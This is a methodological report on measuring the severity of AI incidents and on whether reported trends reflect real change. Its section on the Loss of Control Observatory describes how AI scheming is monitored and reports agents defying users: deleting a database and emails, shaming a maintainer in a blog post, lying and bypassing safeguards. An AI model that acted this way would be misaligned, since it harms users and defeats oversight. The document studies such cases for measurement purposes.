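Wrong labels do little damage to a randomised trial if they are about equally common in both groups. A count of severe AI incidents has no comparison group to cancel such errors, so if a committee rejected a quarter of the "severe" labels, the count would fall by a quarter. The finding that adjudication rarely changes a trial's conclusions is therefore not a reason for incident databases to skip it.

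### Which remedies would work for AI incidents rated from text?

The table ranks the remedies mainly by the strength of the evidence, then by the size of the effect. Ranking by size alone would put structured questions first, although the evidence for them comes from a few small studies that contradict one another.

| Rank | Remedy | Change in agreement | Design | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
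| 1 | Show raters the patient's own answers | ICC up by 0.09 for the median symptom, and by 0.18 at most | randomised trial, 1,013 patients | only if the victim's account is available |
| 2 | Combine independent ratings | kappa from 0.48 to 0.59 with central adjudication | one small comparison, supported by theory | yes |
| 3 | Write criteria for each kind of event | ICC up by 0.15 for covered events, down by 0.38 for others | before and after, no control group | yes |
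| 4 | Give raters fixed questions | kappa up in five studies, down in two | small studies, many at risk of bias | yes, if raters put the questions to the report |
| 5 | Train raters | kappa up by 0.13, partly for other reasons | comparison across different studies | yes |
| 6 | Discuss until reviewers agree | no gain between pairs | second review of 119 records | yes, but with no proven benefit |

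The top-ranked remedy is the hardest to apply to AI incidents, because news stories often leave out the victim's own account. A court filing or an interview may include that account, and both raters should see it. The gains in the trial were largest for psychological and cognitive symptoms, so the victim's account probably matters most for psychological harm. If a language model rates such harm from a summary, as in MIT's tracker, the summary needs to keep the victim's description.

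Combining independent ratings is the easiest remedy to copy, because an organisation only has to collect the ratings before anyone discusses them. Repeated runs of one language model would not count as independent ratings.

Event-specific criteria also suit written reports. Reviewers in the 2021 neonatal study reached an ICC of 0.63 from forms alone, without training. But an AI scale with precise criteria only for deaths and financial losses could have the same weakness as the neonatal scale, with reviewers agreeing well on those harms and poorly on the rest.

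The two neonatal validation studies also suggest a remedy that nobody seems to have tested properly. Salaets and colleagues expect the best reliability from structured forms that summarise each case and contain every fact the criteria require. Their own observers worked at the bedside and could check anything, but might notice different things. Lewis and colleagues' reviewers all read the same forms, but these lacked important facts. A complete standard form could give all raters the same facts and leave out nothing they need. Maintainers of AI incident databases could test this by having one group of raters grade incidents from news stories and another grade the same incidents from completed forms. Each rater in a pair would need a form filled in by a different person, because a shared form would hide any disagreement about what the news stories meant.

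## When does a rise in severity reflect a change in the world?

Raters who agree perfectly with one another can still produce a false trend if they all become harsher in the same year. A rise in reported severity is good evidence of worse harm only if the raters, the rubric and the flow of reports stayed the same, or if someone measured how much each of them changed. Neither of the two AI trends examined here meets this standard. Incidents with several serious harms nearly doubled in MIT's tracker, and cases of misbehaving AI rose fivefold at the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project. The Observatory's rise is harder to explain away, but it is a rise in the number of cases, not in their severity.

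### Why small errors move a count of severe incidents

Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents, and 20 of them (2%) are truly severe. Raters catch 80% of the severe ones and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. They rate about 97% of the incidents correctly, but nearly two thirds of the 45 they report as severe are mistakes. The table shows what they would report the following year, again from 1,000 incidents, if one or two things changed.

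| What changes | Truly severe | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported as severe | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 16 | 29 | 45 | none |
| Severe incidents double | 40 | 32 | 29 | 61 | +34% |
| False-flag rate rises from 3% to 5% | 20 | 16 | 49 | 65 | +43% |
| Catch rate rises from 80% to 100% | 20 | 20 | 29 | 49 | +9% |
| Severe incidents halve, and false-flag rate rises to 5% | 10 | 8 | 50 | 58 | +27% |

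When severe harm doubles, the count rises by only a third, because the number of false alarms stays at 29. A slightly harsher standard raises the count by more than that. In the last row, the count rises by a quarter even though severe harm falls by half.

The false-flag rate has so much influence because it applies to 980 incidents, while the catch rate applies to only 20. An organisation that wants a trustworthy count of severe incidents should therefore worry more about raters overrating ordinary incidents than about raters missing severe ones. For triage, missing severe incidents is the greater concern.

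### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. If $q$ is the share of incidents that raters flag as severe, $s$ the catch rate, $f$ the false-flag rate and $\pi$ the true share of severe incidents, then $q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

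For the first row of the table, the formula gives (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02, which is correct. If severe incidents double, $q$ becomes 0.0608 and the formula gives 0.04, which is also correct.

The correction must use $s$ and $f$ for the raters who did that year's work. If the false-flag rate has risen to 5% and the analyst still uses last year's 3%, the formula gives a corrected share of 0.045. That is more than double the previous year's corrected share, while the raw count rose only 43%, so the outdated correction is more misleading than no correction.

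Measuring the two rates requires rechecking many incidents. Suppose reviewers recheck 300 incidents that are not severe and find that raters had flagged 9 of them. The estimated false-flag rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The corrected share of severe incidents is nearly 4% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end. Estimating the false-flag rate to within one percentage point would require rechecking about 1,100 non-severe incidents. The catch rate is harder to estimate because a random sample of 1,000 incidents would contain only about 20 severe ones. If raters had caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 58% to 92%.

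Correcting for rating errors also requires knowing which incidents were truly severe. Doctors can often check a screening test against a biopsy, but AI incidents have no equivalent, and the two experts in MIT's pilot agreed only weakly on severity. Ratings from a panel of careful reviewers with fuller information could serve as the reference instead. The corrected figure would then estimate how many incidents that panel would call severe, which is a more modest claim but still useful if the panel's standard stays the same.

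### Raters who change their minds

Software security provides a direct test of whether raters apply the same standard over time. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a rater's answers to eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical". Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 59 CVSS users to rate two flaws they had rated nine months earlier. About 68% put at least one flaw in a different band the second time.

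Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. The proportion ranged from 34% for a flaw that reveals which software a server runs to 56% for a missing protection on browser cookies. Across all four flaws, 27 ratings went up and 24 went down, so the changes look like scatter rather than a shift towards harsher or milder ratings.

The study is too small to rule out drift, however. The net upward movement was 3 ratings in 118, or 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9% to +14%. A shift as small as the one from 3% to 5% in the table above would not show up.

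The flaws were also harder to rate than average. Wunder and colleagues picked two of them because raters had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws, and some raters don't consider the other two to be vulnerabilities. Raters would probably change their minds less often about ordinary flaws.

In most databases, random rating errors inflate the count of severe incidents. Many more incidents fall just below the "severe" line than just above it, so errors that are equally likely in either direction push more incidents up across the line than down. This inflation is constant as long as the amount of error is. But if a hasty team takes over from a careful one, random errors will grow and the count of severe incidents will rise, even though the new team is no harsher on average.

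Raters can also drift without breaking any rule. One participant picked an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to "low", because answering honestly gave a result that seemed too high. If a rater works backwards like this, any change in their sense of what is serious will affect the scores, however factual the questions are. Written guidance can't prevent this if people don't read it, and about 30% of the 196 people in the main survey had never consulted the CVSS documentation. Those who used it while rating did better, but years of experience made no difference.

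### When the rubric changes

The CTCAE shows how much a rubric can change between versions. In *Impact of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) evolution* (Spampinato, Tanderup and colleagues, 2025), six radiation oncologists compared versions 3.0 (2006) and 5.0 (2017) on 118 adverse events relevant to radiotherapy for gynaecological cancers.

Version 5.0 no longer has a grade 4 for 22% of these events. Patients who would once have received a 4 must now get another grade, so a newer trial would report fewer grade 4 events than an older one even if its patients fared equally badly. At least five of the six oncologists agreed that the clinical meaning of grade 3 had changed for 30% of the events, and the meaning of grade 2 for 31%. They found that 51% of the grade 3 definitions had fewer objective details, such as which drug or procedure a patient needed. Without such details,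 grades depend more on the clinician's judgement, so grades in a later trial may be more scattered as well as based on a different standard.

Spampinato and colleagues compared definitions but did not grade the same patients under both versions, so their study shows where grades could change but not by how much. The oncologists often disagreed about how the changes would affect the number of events at grade 3 or above. A reader who knows that a rubric has changed therefore can't assume which way the trend will be wrong.

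MIT's tracker had a break of this kind in June 2025, when the project replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale and rewrote the definitions to remove ambiguities, according to the AI Incident Tracker release notes (2025). It also changed how the software processes reports. No formula converts an old 6 into a new level, because the definitions changed along with the numbers.

The project handled the break well by rerating every incident with the new version, so a chart made entirely from the new ratings is internally consistent. A chart that joined old ratings for 2023 to new ratings for 2024 could not reliably show whether severity had changed.

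### When a new model does the rating

MIT now plans to re-rate the whole database with a different model and revised instructions. The new ratings should again be consistent with each other but not with earlier ones. A reader who compares the refreshed charts with older figures in *Time* or the 2026 World Disasters Report may see a change in severity that comes only from the new model and instructions.

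The size of the break is hard to predict, but it could be large. MIT warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow band. If the old model seldom used levels 4 and 5 and its successor uses the full range, the number of incidents rated severe will jump for every year at once. Better instructions can also raise ratings. In MIT's pilot, 57% of the errors on the EU AI Act scale were ratings that were too low and 43% were too high, so correcting them would raise the average slightly.

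Re-rating incidents with a model may bias comparisons between years. The model may have learned during training how a 2019 incident ended, but not how last month's did. MIT told its human reviewers to ignore outside knowledge, but nobody can be sure that a model ignores it. If knowing the outcome leads the model to rate older incidents as more severe, the re-rating would hide a real rise in severity.

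MIT's planned checks against human-reviewed incidents would detect a new model that rates much less accurately than the old one. To measure how much the change of model shifts the ratings, MIT would also have to publish both models' ratings of the same incidents.

### When the reports change

Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that affect a raw count of incidents: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how widely people use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Only the last shows whether AI systems have become more dangerous.

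Case counts can be badly misleading when a database mixes entries about individual cases with entries that cover many people. In one search for entries about chatbots and self-harm, the entries for 2025 represented at least 10,014 cases and those for 2024 only two. Taken literally, that would be a 5,000-fold rise in harm in a year, but one of the 2025 entries that cover many people is based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. A company's decision to publish an estimate can therefore outweigh every individual case in the database.

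*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its controls. If new rules or public pressure made them report more, the number of grave incidents on record would rise, and the rise would partly be a sign that the rules were working.

Journalists' interest in AI incidents also changes. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in *Time*, says that reports of AI incidents grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the growth. Yet the OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Neither figure is adjusted for the amount of AI use, as an estimate of danger would need to be.

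Reporters' interest can also shift toward more severe incidents. A silly AI mistake could make the news when such mistakes were a novelty, but once they are common, reporters may cover only the worst. The average severity of recorded incidents will then rise even if the average mistake is no more severe.

A change in the mix of incidents can alter the raters' overall error rate. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of incidents involving physical harm or lost money as severe, but 5% of those involving offensive content, where the definitions are vaguer. If content incidents grow from a quarter of the database to half, the overall false-flag rate rises from 2% to 3%, even though the model, the rubric and the severity of each kind of incident have not changed. This could well be happening in MIT's tracker, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voice or images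 now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022.

#### Older incidents have fuller records

Reports about an incident accumulate for years, and deaths, diagnoses and final losses tend to come out late. An incident from 2019 may have a court judgment and an official inquiry behind it, while one from last month may have only a news story from the day it happened. Recent incidents will therefore look milder than they were, and their ratings should rise when someone rates them again with the fuller record.

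Incident counts for recent months are also incomplete. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 109 entries added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, and stresses that not all of them describe events from those three months. The database lists 148 new entries for May to July (AI Incident Database, 2026). The 36% increase measures how many entries the editors added, and a chart of incidents by date of occurrence could look quite different.

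Late information mostly hides a rise in severity rather than creating a false one. But an analyst comparing this year's incidents with last year's needs to allow the same amount of time for information to emerge about each set. Otherwise, severity may appear to fall steadily only because the newer incidents are more recent.

### What the MIT tracker's trends support

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of reported incidents with moderate or high severity in several types of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But the database as a whole was also growing quickly. If total reports grew by 50% that year, as Booth's figures suggest, the share of such incidents rose by between a quarter and a third.

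The errors described above could produce a rise of that size. In the 1,000-incident example, the share of incidents reported as severe would rise by 30% if the false-flag rate went from 3% to about 4.4%. The tracker's actual category includes moderate harm, so it probably covers more than 2% of incidents and is less sensitive to false flags. But nobody has published the tracker's false-flag rate for any year, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from false flags.

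The number of harm types per incident can rise without individual incidents getting worse. A voice-cloning fraud can easily score for lost money, psychological harm and invaded privacy, while a car crash may score only for physical harm and property damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that malicious use makes up a growing proportion of multi-harm incidents, so part of the rise may reflect a shift towards crimes that cause many types of harm. That shift may be a real change in the world. The tracker's move from ten harm types to 13 would also raise the number of incidents that score for several types, unless the charts keep to the original ten.

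The tracker supports the narrower claim that a language model rates many more incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2024 than from 2023 as at least moderately harmful in several ways.

A second trend may have an even simpler explanation. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, the severity of toxic and malicious content rises over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. But that rating also covers incidents with no harm of that type, so a car crash counts as "negligible" for toxic content. As deepfakes and scams take up more of the database, the "negligible" share will shrink even if the content is no more toxic than before. Restricting the chart to incidents that involve harmful content would show whether any of the trend remains.

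The tracker also rates incidents by the risk tiers of the EU AI Act. The share in the top tier, "unacceptable", has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This category is rare, and models did worst on this scale in MIT's pilot. If raters caught 80% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, they would report a share of 4% when the real share was 1%. The steady rise may be real, but it is the weakest of the three findings.

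Outside users have been more careful than these examples might suggest. Booth used the tracker to follow trends in types of risk rather than severity, and told readers that researchers had yet to fully validate the tool. Reports of malicious AI use, especially for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Total reports grew about 2.25-fold from 2022 to 2024, so general growth in reporting would not explain an eightfold rise, and ordinary classification errors probably wouldn't either. But journalists may have become especially interested in scams, which would also increase the number of reports.

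### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Observatory looks for AI systems that act against their users' wishes or hide what they are doing. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method in *Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. ("Scheming" means secretly pursuing goals that the people in charge did not intend.) The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat.

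A cheap language model removed most of the irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026.

| Score | What it takes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | clear evidence, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about credibility | 516 |
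| 6 | strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | strong, verifiable evidence of significant misbehaviour or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | as for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or showing both misbehaviour and concealment | 1 |
| 9 | unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. The same act could score 5 with a cropped screenshot as evidence and 6 or 7 with a complete chat log. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intend the scores as a guide to what to investigate first, not as an absolute measure of severity.

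The model also scored each post for harm, from 0 for no adverse consequences to 6 for global and irrecoverable ones. The reported trend is in the number of incidents, not in harm. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse. The worse ones, such as an AI agent's deletion of a live database with two and a half years of students' work, were hard to attribute to scheming, because the agent may have misunderstood its task.

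#### Did the rise outpace the growth in posting?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues did what few incident trackers do and compared their count with the growth of the material it came from.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
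| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

Neither general growth in complaints about AI nor a steady rate of false alarms can explain the rise. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were mistakes, the false-flag rate would be 0.21% of screened posts. At that rate, the last month's 53,449 posts would produce about 112 false incidents, leaving more than 200 to explain. The rater did not change either, since one model, Opus 4.6, scored the posts. It came out in February 2026, so it must have rated the earlier months in retrospect.

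Merging posts about the same event probably made the measured rise smaller, if anything. One story about an agent that deleted a user's emails accounted for 112 posts but counts once. The software also merges similar-sounding posts if they involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. As cases become more common, it will more often merge two separate ones by mistake. The researchers checked by hand only groups of three or more posts.

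The absolute numbers are less certain than the growth. Two experts who scored 52 posts agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.70, far above the 0.31 in MIT's pilot, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But the researchers chose a mix of posts with clear examples of each behaviour and posts with none, which makes agreement easier. The test was also too small to rule out a false-flag rate of several per cent, even if the model had made no false flags, and only 0.5% of the screened posts became credible reports.

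The false-flag rate may also have changed along with the posts. From November 2025 to March 2026, companies released a series of models better at acting on their own, along with OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents. People who use agents for work can post a log of what the agent did, which is better evidence than an anecdote and gets a higher score. Publicity could have had a similar effect. The only incident to score 8 happened in February, when an agent published a blog post shaming a software maintainer for rejecting its code. It counts once, but the story may have prompted other users to share cases they would not otherwise have posted.

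Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise may reflect wider use of agents, more capable models, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave, and that their method can't separate these causes. That would require knowing how many times people used the agents without trouble, and only the companies have those figures. The data are good evidence that X users posted many more well-documented cases of AI systems defying or deceiving them, but they don't show that a typical agent became less trustworthy or that the cases became more harmful.

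#### The July "record"

The Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). It had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If its method stayed the same, the count must have fallen by about half between March and June, and the July rise only returned it to roughly its earlier level. If the method changed, the two periods aren't comparable.

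Eastern Eye also reports that a growing proportion of incidents were of higher severity because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved. This claim is about how the AI systems behaved, and the Observatory stressed that most of its incidents had caused no significant harm. If "higher severity" refers to the 0-to-9 score, better screenshots could also have contributed to the rise. The Observatory could settle this by having the model score the quality of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour separately, and reporting a trend for each.

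The OECD's monitor classifies news of the July count as a single AI incident, in an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The AI-generated explanation for this label cites injury to people through cyberattacks. A tally of the monitor's entries therefore includes over 300 mostly harmless cases as one harmful event, which was added only because another organisation published a count.

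## What rubric and rating procedure would make severity trends meaningful?

A severity trend is meaningful if readers can rule out a change in the raters, the rubric or the records as its cause. Raters would need to record the facts of each incident before judging it, apply written criteria for each type of harm, and regularly re-rate a fixed set of old incidents to check that their standard hasn't changed. None of the main AI incident databases does all of this, and nobody has tested the whole combination, so the design below rests on evidence about its parts.

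### Record the facts before rating them

Each rater should complete a form recording the facts of the incident before choosing a severity level. If two raters disagree, anyone can compare their forms to see whether they read the reports differently. If they recorded the same facts, the rubric needs a clearer rule.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a list of facts that companies should have to report, including how many people the harm reached, how long it lasted, how often it recurred, and whether the victims can be made at least as well off as before. They leave the severity scale to later research. Databases that depend on news stories need a shorter form, because reporters rarely cover all of these facts.

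| Fact | What the rater enters | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | lowest and highest plausible number | count the people harmed, not everyone who used the system |
| Worst physical injury | death, permanent injury, hospital stay, other injury, or none | use the latest medical information in the record |
| Money lost | lowest and highest plausible amount | subtract refunds |
| Reversibility | what the victims got back and what they can't get back | an apology doesn't count |
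| What stopped the harm | a person, luck, a safeguard in the system, or nothing | name the person or safeguard |
| Strength of evidence | official finding or company admission; documents or several independent reports; a single allegation | enter it separately for each fact |

The rating form needs its own field for strength of evidence, which is separate from the severity of the harm. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to distinguish what a source alleges from what it establishes, and severity ratings should keep that distinction. If only one source alleges a death, the incident is still rated as a death, and the evidence field shows that only one source reported it.

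The form also needs a cutoff date for evidence. Records of older incidents are fuller, so raters should judge every incident from what was public a fixed time after its first report, such as six months. Organisations that need a rating sooner can publish a provisional one and exclude it from the trend.

All this takes time, and many fields will stay blank, as Kumar and colleagues found with financial loss and reversibility. For medical trials, Lewis and colleagues suggest building the severity criteria into the report form, so that staff at the scene record the treatments a patient needed and whether the change in the patient was minor or major. Databases that rely on the press can't do this, but regulators who require companies to report AI incidents could.

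### Rate actual and potential harm separately

Each incident should get one rating for the harm that happened and another for the harm that nearly happened. A single rating for both can rise because accidents got worse or because journalists covered more near misses, and a reader can't tell which.

An incident's actual and potential harm ratings can differ widely. In one incident that Gomez and colleagues studied, security researchers opened an exposed database at the AI-agent platform Moltbook in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm 2 or 3 on a five-level scale and the potential harm 4 or 5.

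Raters need a rule for how far to imagine when they rate potential harm. A simple rule is to remove whatever stopped the harm and leave every other fact unchanged. If a worker switched off a robot, the rater asks what would have happened if the worker had been looking the other way, but doesn't also imagine a more crowded factory. For Moltbook, the rater imagines criminals in place of the researchers, but still has to guess what the criminals would have done with the tokens. Raters will therefore agree less about potential harm than about actual harm, and an organisation that lacks the resources to rate both well should chart only actual harm.

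### Write criteria for each type of harm

Salaets and colleagues give both generic and specific criteria for grading the severity of events in newborn patients. Under the generic criteria, an event is moderate if it causes "minor changes" in the baby's normal behaviour or care and severe if it causes major ones. The specific criteria for apnoea, or pauses in breathing, leave much less to interpretation. A pause is grade 1 if it ends by itself and grade 2 if the baby responds to stimulation or a brief increase in oxygen. Grade 3 includes babies who need stimulation and a sustained increase in oxygen, and grade 4 includes those who urgently need a breathing tube. In their study, agreement was much higher for events with specific criteria than for the rest.

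Financial regulation has comparable rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets thresholds for computer failures at banks and other financial firms, including more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues contrast these with the phrase "serious harm to a person's health" in the EU's AI Act, which gives developers no measurable threshold.

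Severity criteria for AI incidents should name things a rater can find in a report, such as a hospital stay, a lost job or a wrongful arrest. If a level has several conditions, the rubric should state whether an incident must meet one or all of them. It should also list borderline cases under the harm type where they belong. Otherwise, raters could file a wrongful arrest under rights, psychological harm or discrimination, much as some neonatal reviewers graded pneumonia using the sepsis table.

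A scale with thirteen harm types and five levels for each needs 65 definitions, all of which somebody has to write and test. Even then, the levels won't be comparable across types, as Mylius accepts for his own scale. Making them comparable would require deciding, for example, which privacy breaches are as severe as a broken leg, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons involve value judgements. An organisation can avoid most of these judgements by never adding up or ranking levels across types.

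### Allow raters to answer "unknown"

On MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale that the incident tracker now uses, the lowest level mixes incidents that caused no harm with those whose harm nobody reported. A rubric for trends needs three more answers besides the levels:

- "none", if the reports establish that there was no harm of this type
- "not reported", if the reports don't mention it
- "unknown", if the reports show that there was harm but not how much

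Mengesha and colleagues provide a model for deciding when not to give an estimate. They sort their estimates into four tiers of evidence, from direct measurement down to abstention. They abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they regard abstention as a valid finding. For severity, a rater could convert the lowest and highest estimates into severity levels. If both fall in the same level, the rater would enter that level. If they fall in neighbouring levels, the rater would enter both, and if they are further apart, the rater would enter "unknown".

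Suppose that in one year raters call 40 of 1,000 incidents severe and mark 150 as unknown. The next year, they call 60 of another 1,000 severe and mark 100 as unknown. Severe incidents appear to have risen by half, but all 20 extra cases could come from the 50 incidents that raters would have marked unknown a year earlier. Readers could not see this possibility if the rubric had no "unknown" label.

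The drawback is that "unknown" is a comfortable answer for a tired rater. Publishing how often each rater uses it would discourage that.

### Use a profile, not a maximum, for incidents with several harms

An incident that harms people in several ways has a severity level for each type of harm. An organisation can publish either the highest level alone (the maximum) or all the levels (the profile).

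The maximum is simple and suits triage, because an incident that is severe in any respect probably deserves a look. But it ignores all the other category scores, so the Grok images and the chatbot cases, with a 3 in several categories each, would rank no higher than an incident with a single 3.

Rating more harm types also makes it more likely that an error will raise an incident's maximum. Suppose a rater wrongly gives a 4 in 1% of ratings, and these errors are independent. Among incidents with no severe harm, 9.6% will have a maximum of 4 or more with ten harm types, and 12.2% with 13. An organisation that adds three harm types, as MIT has, could therefore see its count of severe incidents grow by a quarter or more from errors alone.

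A profile avoids both problems but gives readers 13 trends instead of one. Even if nothing had changed, and each type had only a 2.5% chance of being marked as rising, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one was marked, and readers would naturally notice that one.

The profile is better for trends. An organisation can limit false alarms by naming in advance the two or three harm types it will treat as headline results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker could support both uses, since it already lets visitors filter incidents by the highest level in any category or by the level in a chosen one. An organisation that must publish a maximum should calculate it from the same harm types every year.

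### One incident under two rubrics

CSET's first severity scale for the AI Incident Database has vague criteria. The table compares its treatment of financial harm with a rewritten row. The rewritten row takes its dollar bands from MIT's grid and closes the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Its conditions about rent, homes and bankruptcy are new, and the whole row is untested.

| Level | CSET's first edition | Rewritten row for actual financial loss |
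|---|---|---|
| 1 | minor expense, easy to remedy | under $10,000 in total |
| 2 | limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties, or nearly | $10,000 to under $1 million; or anyone missed a payment for housing, food or medical care |
| 3 | material effect on financial interests, or nearly | $1 million to under $100 million; or anyone lost their home or went bankrupt |
| 4 | significant disruption of financial interests in a region or country, or nearly | $100 million to under $10 billion; or at least 1,000 people lost their homes or went bankrupt |
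| 5 | serious disruption of financial interests in a country or the world, or nearly | $10 billion or more; or at least 100,000 people lost their homes or went bankrupt |

The rewritten row comes with four rules. An incident qualifies for a level by meeting any one of its conditions, and its rating is the highest level it qualifies for. Raters count money that victims hadn't got back after 90 days. They leave out fines, legal fees and falls in share prices. They convert all amounts to 2026 dollars, because otherwise inflation would slowly push equivalent losses into higher levels.

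Suppose a payroll company's AI agent misreads a new tax table and underpays 1,900 workers at a hospital group in three US states by $1.3 million, or about $680 each. Within 60 days the company repays all but $50,000. A newspaper reports that three workers missed a rent payment. The agent also approves a $6 million transfer to a fraudster's account, but a bank clerk stops it. No report mentions how the workers felt.

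Under CSET's wording, a rater could defend a 1, because the expense was small for most workers and the company remedied it. Another could defend a 3, because a missing $680 materially affects a hospital cleaner. A third might choose 4, because the agent disrupted finances across a region and nearly did much worse. A rater could also choose 2, although its definition doesn't mention money.

| Question | Answer under the rewritten rubric | Deciding fact |
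|---|---|---|
| Actual financial loss | 2 | $50,000 still missing after 90 days; three missed rent payments |
| Potential financial loss | 3 | the $6 million transfer, if the clerk had let it through |
| Psychological harm | not reported | no report covers it |
| Strength of evidence | company admission for the sums, one newspaper for the rent | |

Raters could still disagree about whether the incident caused the missed rent, since a worker may have been behind already. That wouldn't change the rating here, because the missing $50,000 also gives a 2. The transfer is easier to classify. It counts as a near harm because the clerk who stopped it was outside the AI system.

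The rating depends mostly on the rule about refunds. If raters counted the whole $1.3 million, the actual loss would be rated 3. A reader may well think that going unpaid for two months is worse than the rewritten row implies, but can see the rule and recalculate the rating, which CSET's wording doesn't allow.

### Rate blind, and publish the disagreements

Two raters should judge each incident separately, without seeing earlier ratings or other organisations' verdicts. The organisation doing the rating should mix incidents from different years and assign them to raters at random. If one rater handles 2026 and a stricter one handles 2027, the change of rater will look like a change in the severity of incidents.

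The organisation then calculates agreement separately for each harm type and publishes it before anyone discusses a case, because after a discussion the two sets of ratings will agree almost by definition. MIT also measured agreement before its reviewers reached a consensus. Publishing both raters' original ratings takes no extra work and lets outsiders calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

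If the two raters differ, a third can rate the incident without seeing their answers, and the median of the three ratings becomes the official level. Discussion is still useful for finding gaps in the rubric, but pairs of Dutch hospital reviewers who reached a verdict through discussion agreed poorly with a second pair who did the same.

### Re-rate anchor incidents every period

Two raters can agree perfectly while both become stricter. To detect this, an organisation needs anchor incidents, a fixed set of already rated events that raters grade again in each period. Raters should get the same documents each time, without later news, and shouldn't know which incidents are anchors. If the average rating of the anchors rises, the raters have become stricter.

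The number of anchors determines how small a shift an organisation can notice. In the study of software flaws by Wunder and colleagues, 43% of repeat ratings were in a different band after nine months. If every such change were one level, a single rater's average shift would be uncertain by about 0.24 levels either way with 30 anchors, and about 0.13 with 100. A shift of 0.13 is equivalent to about one in eight ratings moving up a level, which could matter a lot at the top of the scale. Anchors just below the "severe" line are the most useful, because a harsher standard will move them first.

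Obscure incidents make better anchors because raters may remember anchors, especially famous ones. A language model used as a rater may also have trained on a published list of anchors and their ratings. Exam boards face similar risks. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, secure testing programmes publish their frameworks and evidence but keep live questions and answer keys private. An incident database could do the same and publish each anchor after retiring it. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the organisation's account of how much its ratings have drifted.

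### Correct for strict and lenient raters

#### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method for comparing people who use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduces it with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity, yet its people report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, report very little, so Bihar would seem healthier than Kerala if judged by the survey answers alone.

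King and colleagues ask respondents to rate themselves, then to use the same scale to rate several invented people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. In a survey about political influence, all the invented people lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to fix the problem, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Since every respondent reads the same descriptions, differences in how they rate Alison and Moses show differences in how they use the scale.

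The same method would work with invented AI incidents. Suppose two raters grade three vignettes, ordered from mild to grave, and one real incident.

| | Mild vignette | Middle vignette | Grave vignette | Real incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Raters A and B both give the real incident a 3, but A gives the same score to the grave vignette and B gives it to the middle one. Replacing each rating with its position in that rater's ranking of the vignettes shows that A considers the incident worse than B does.

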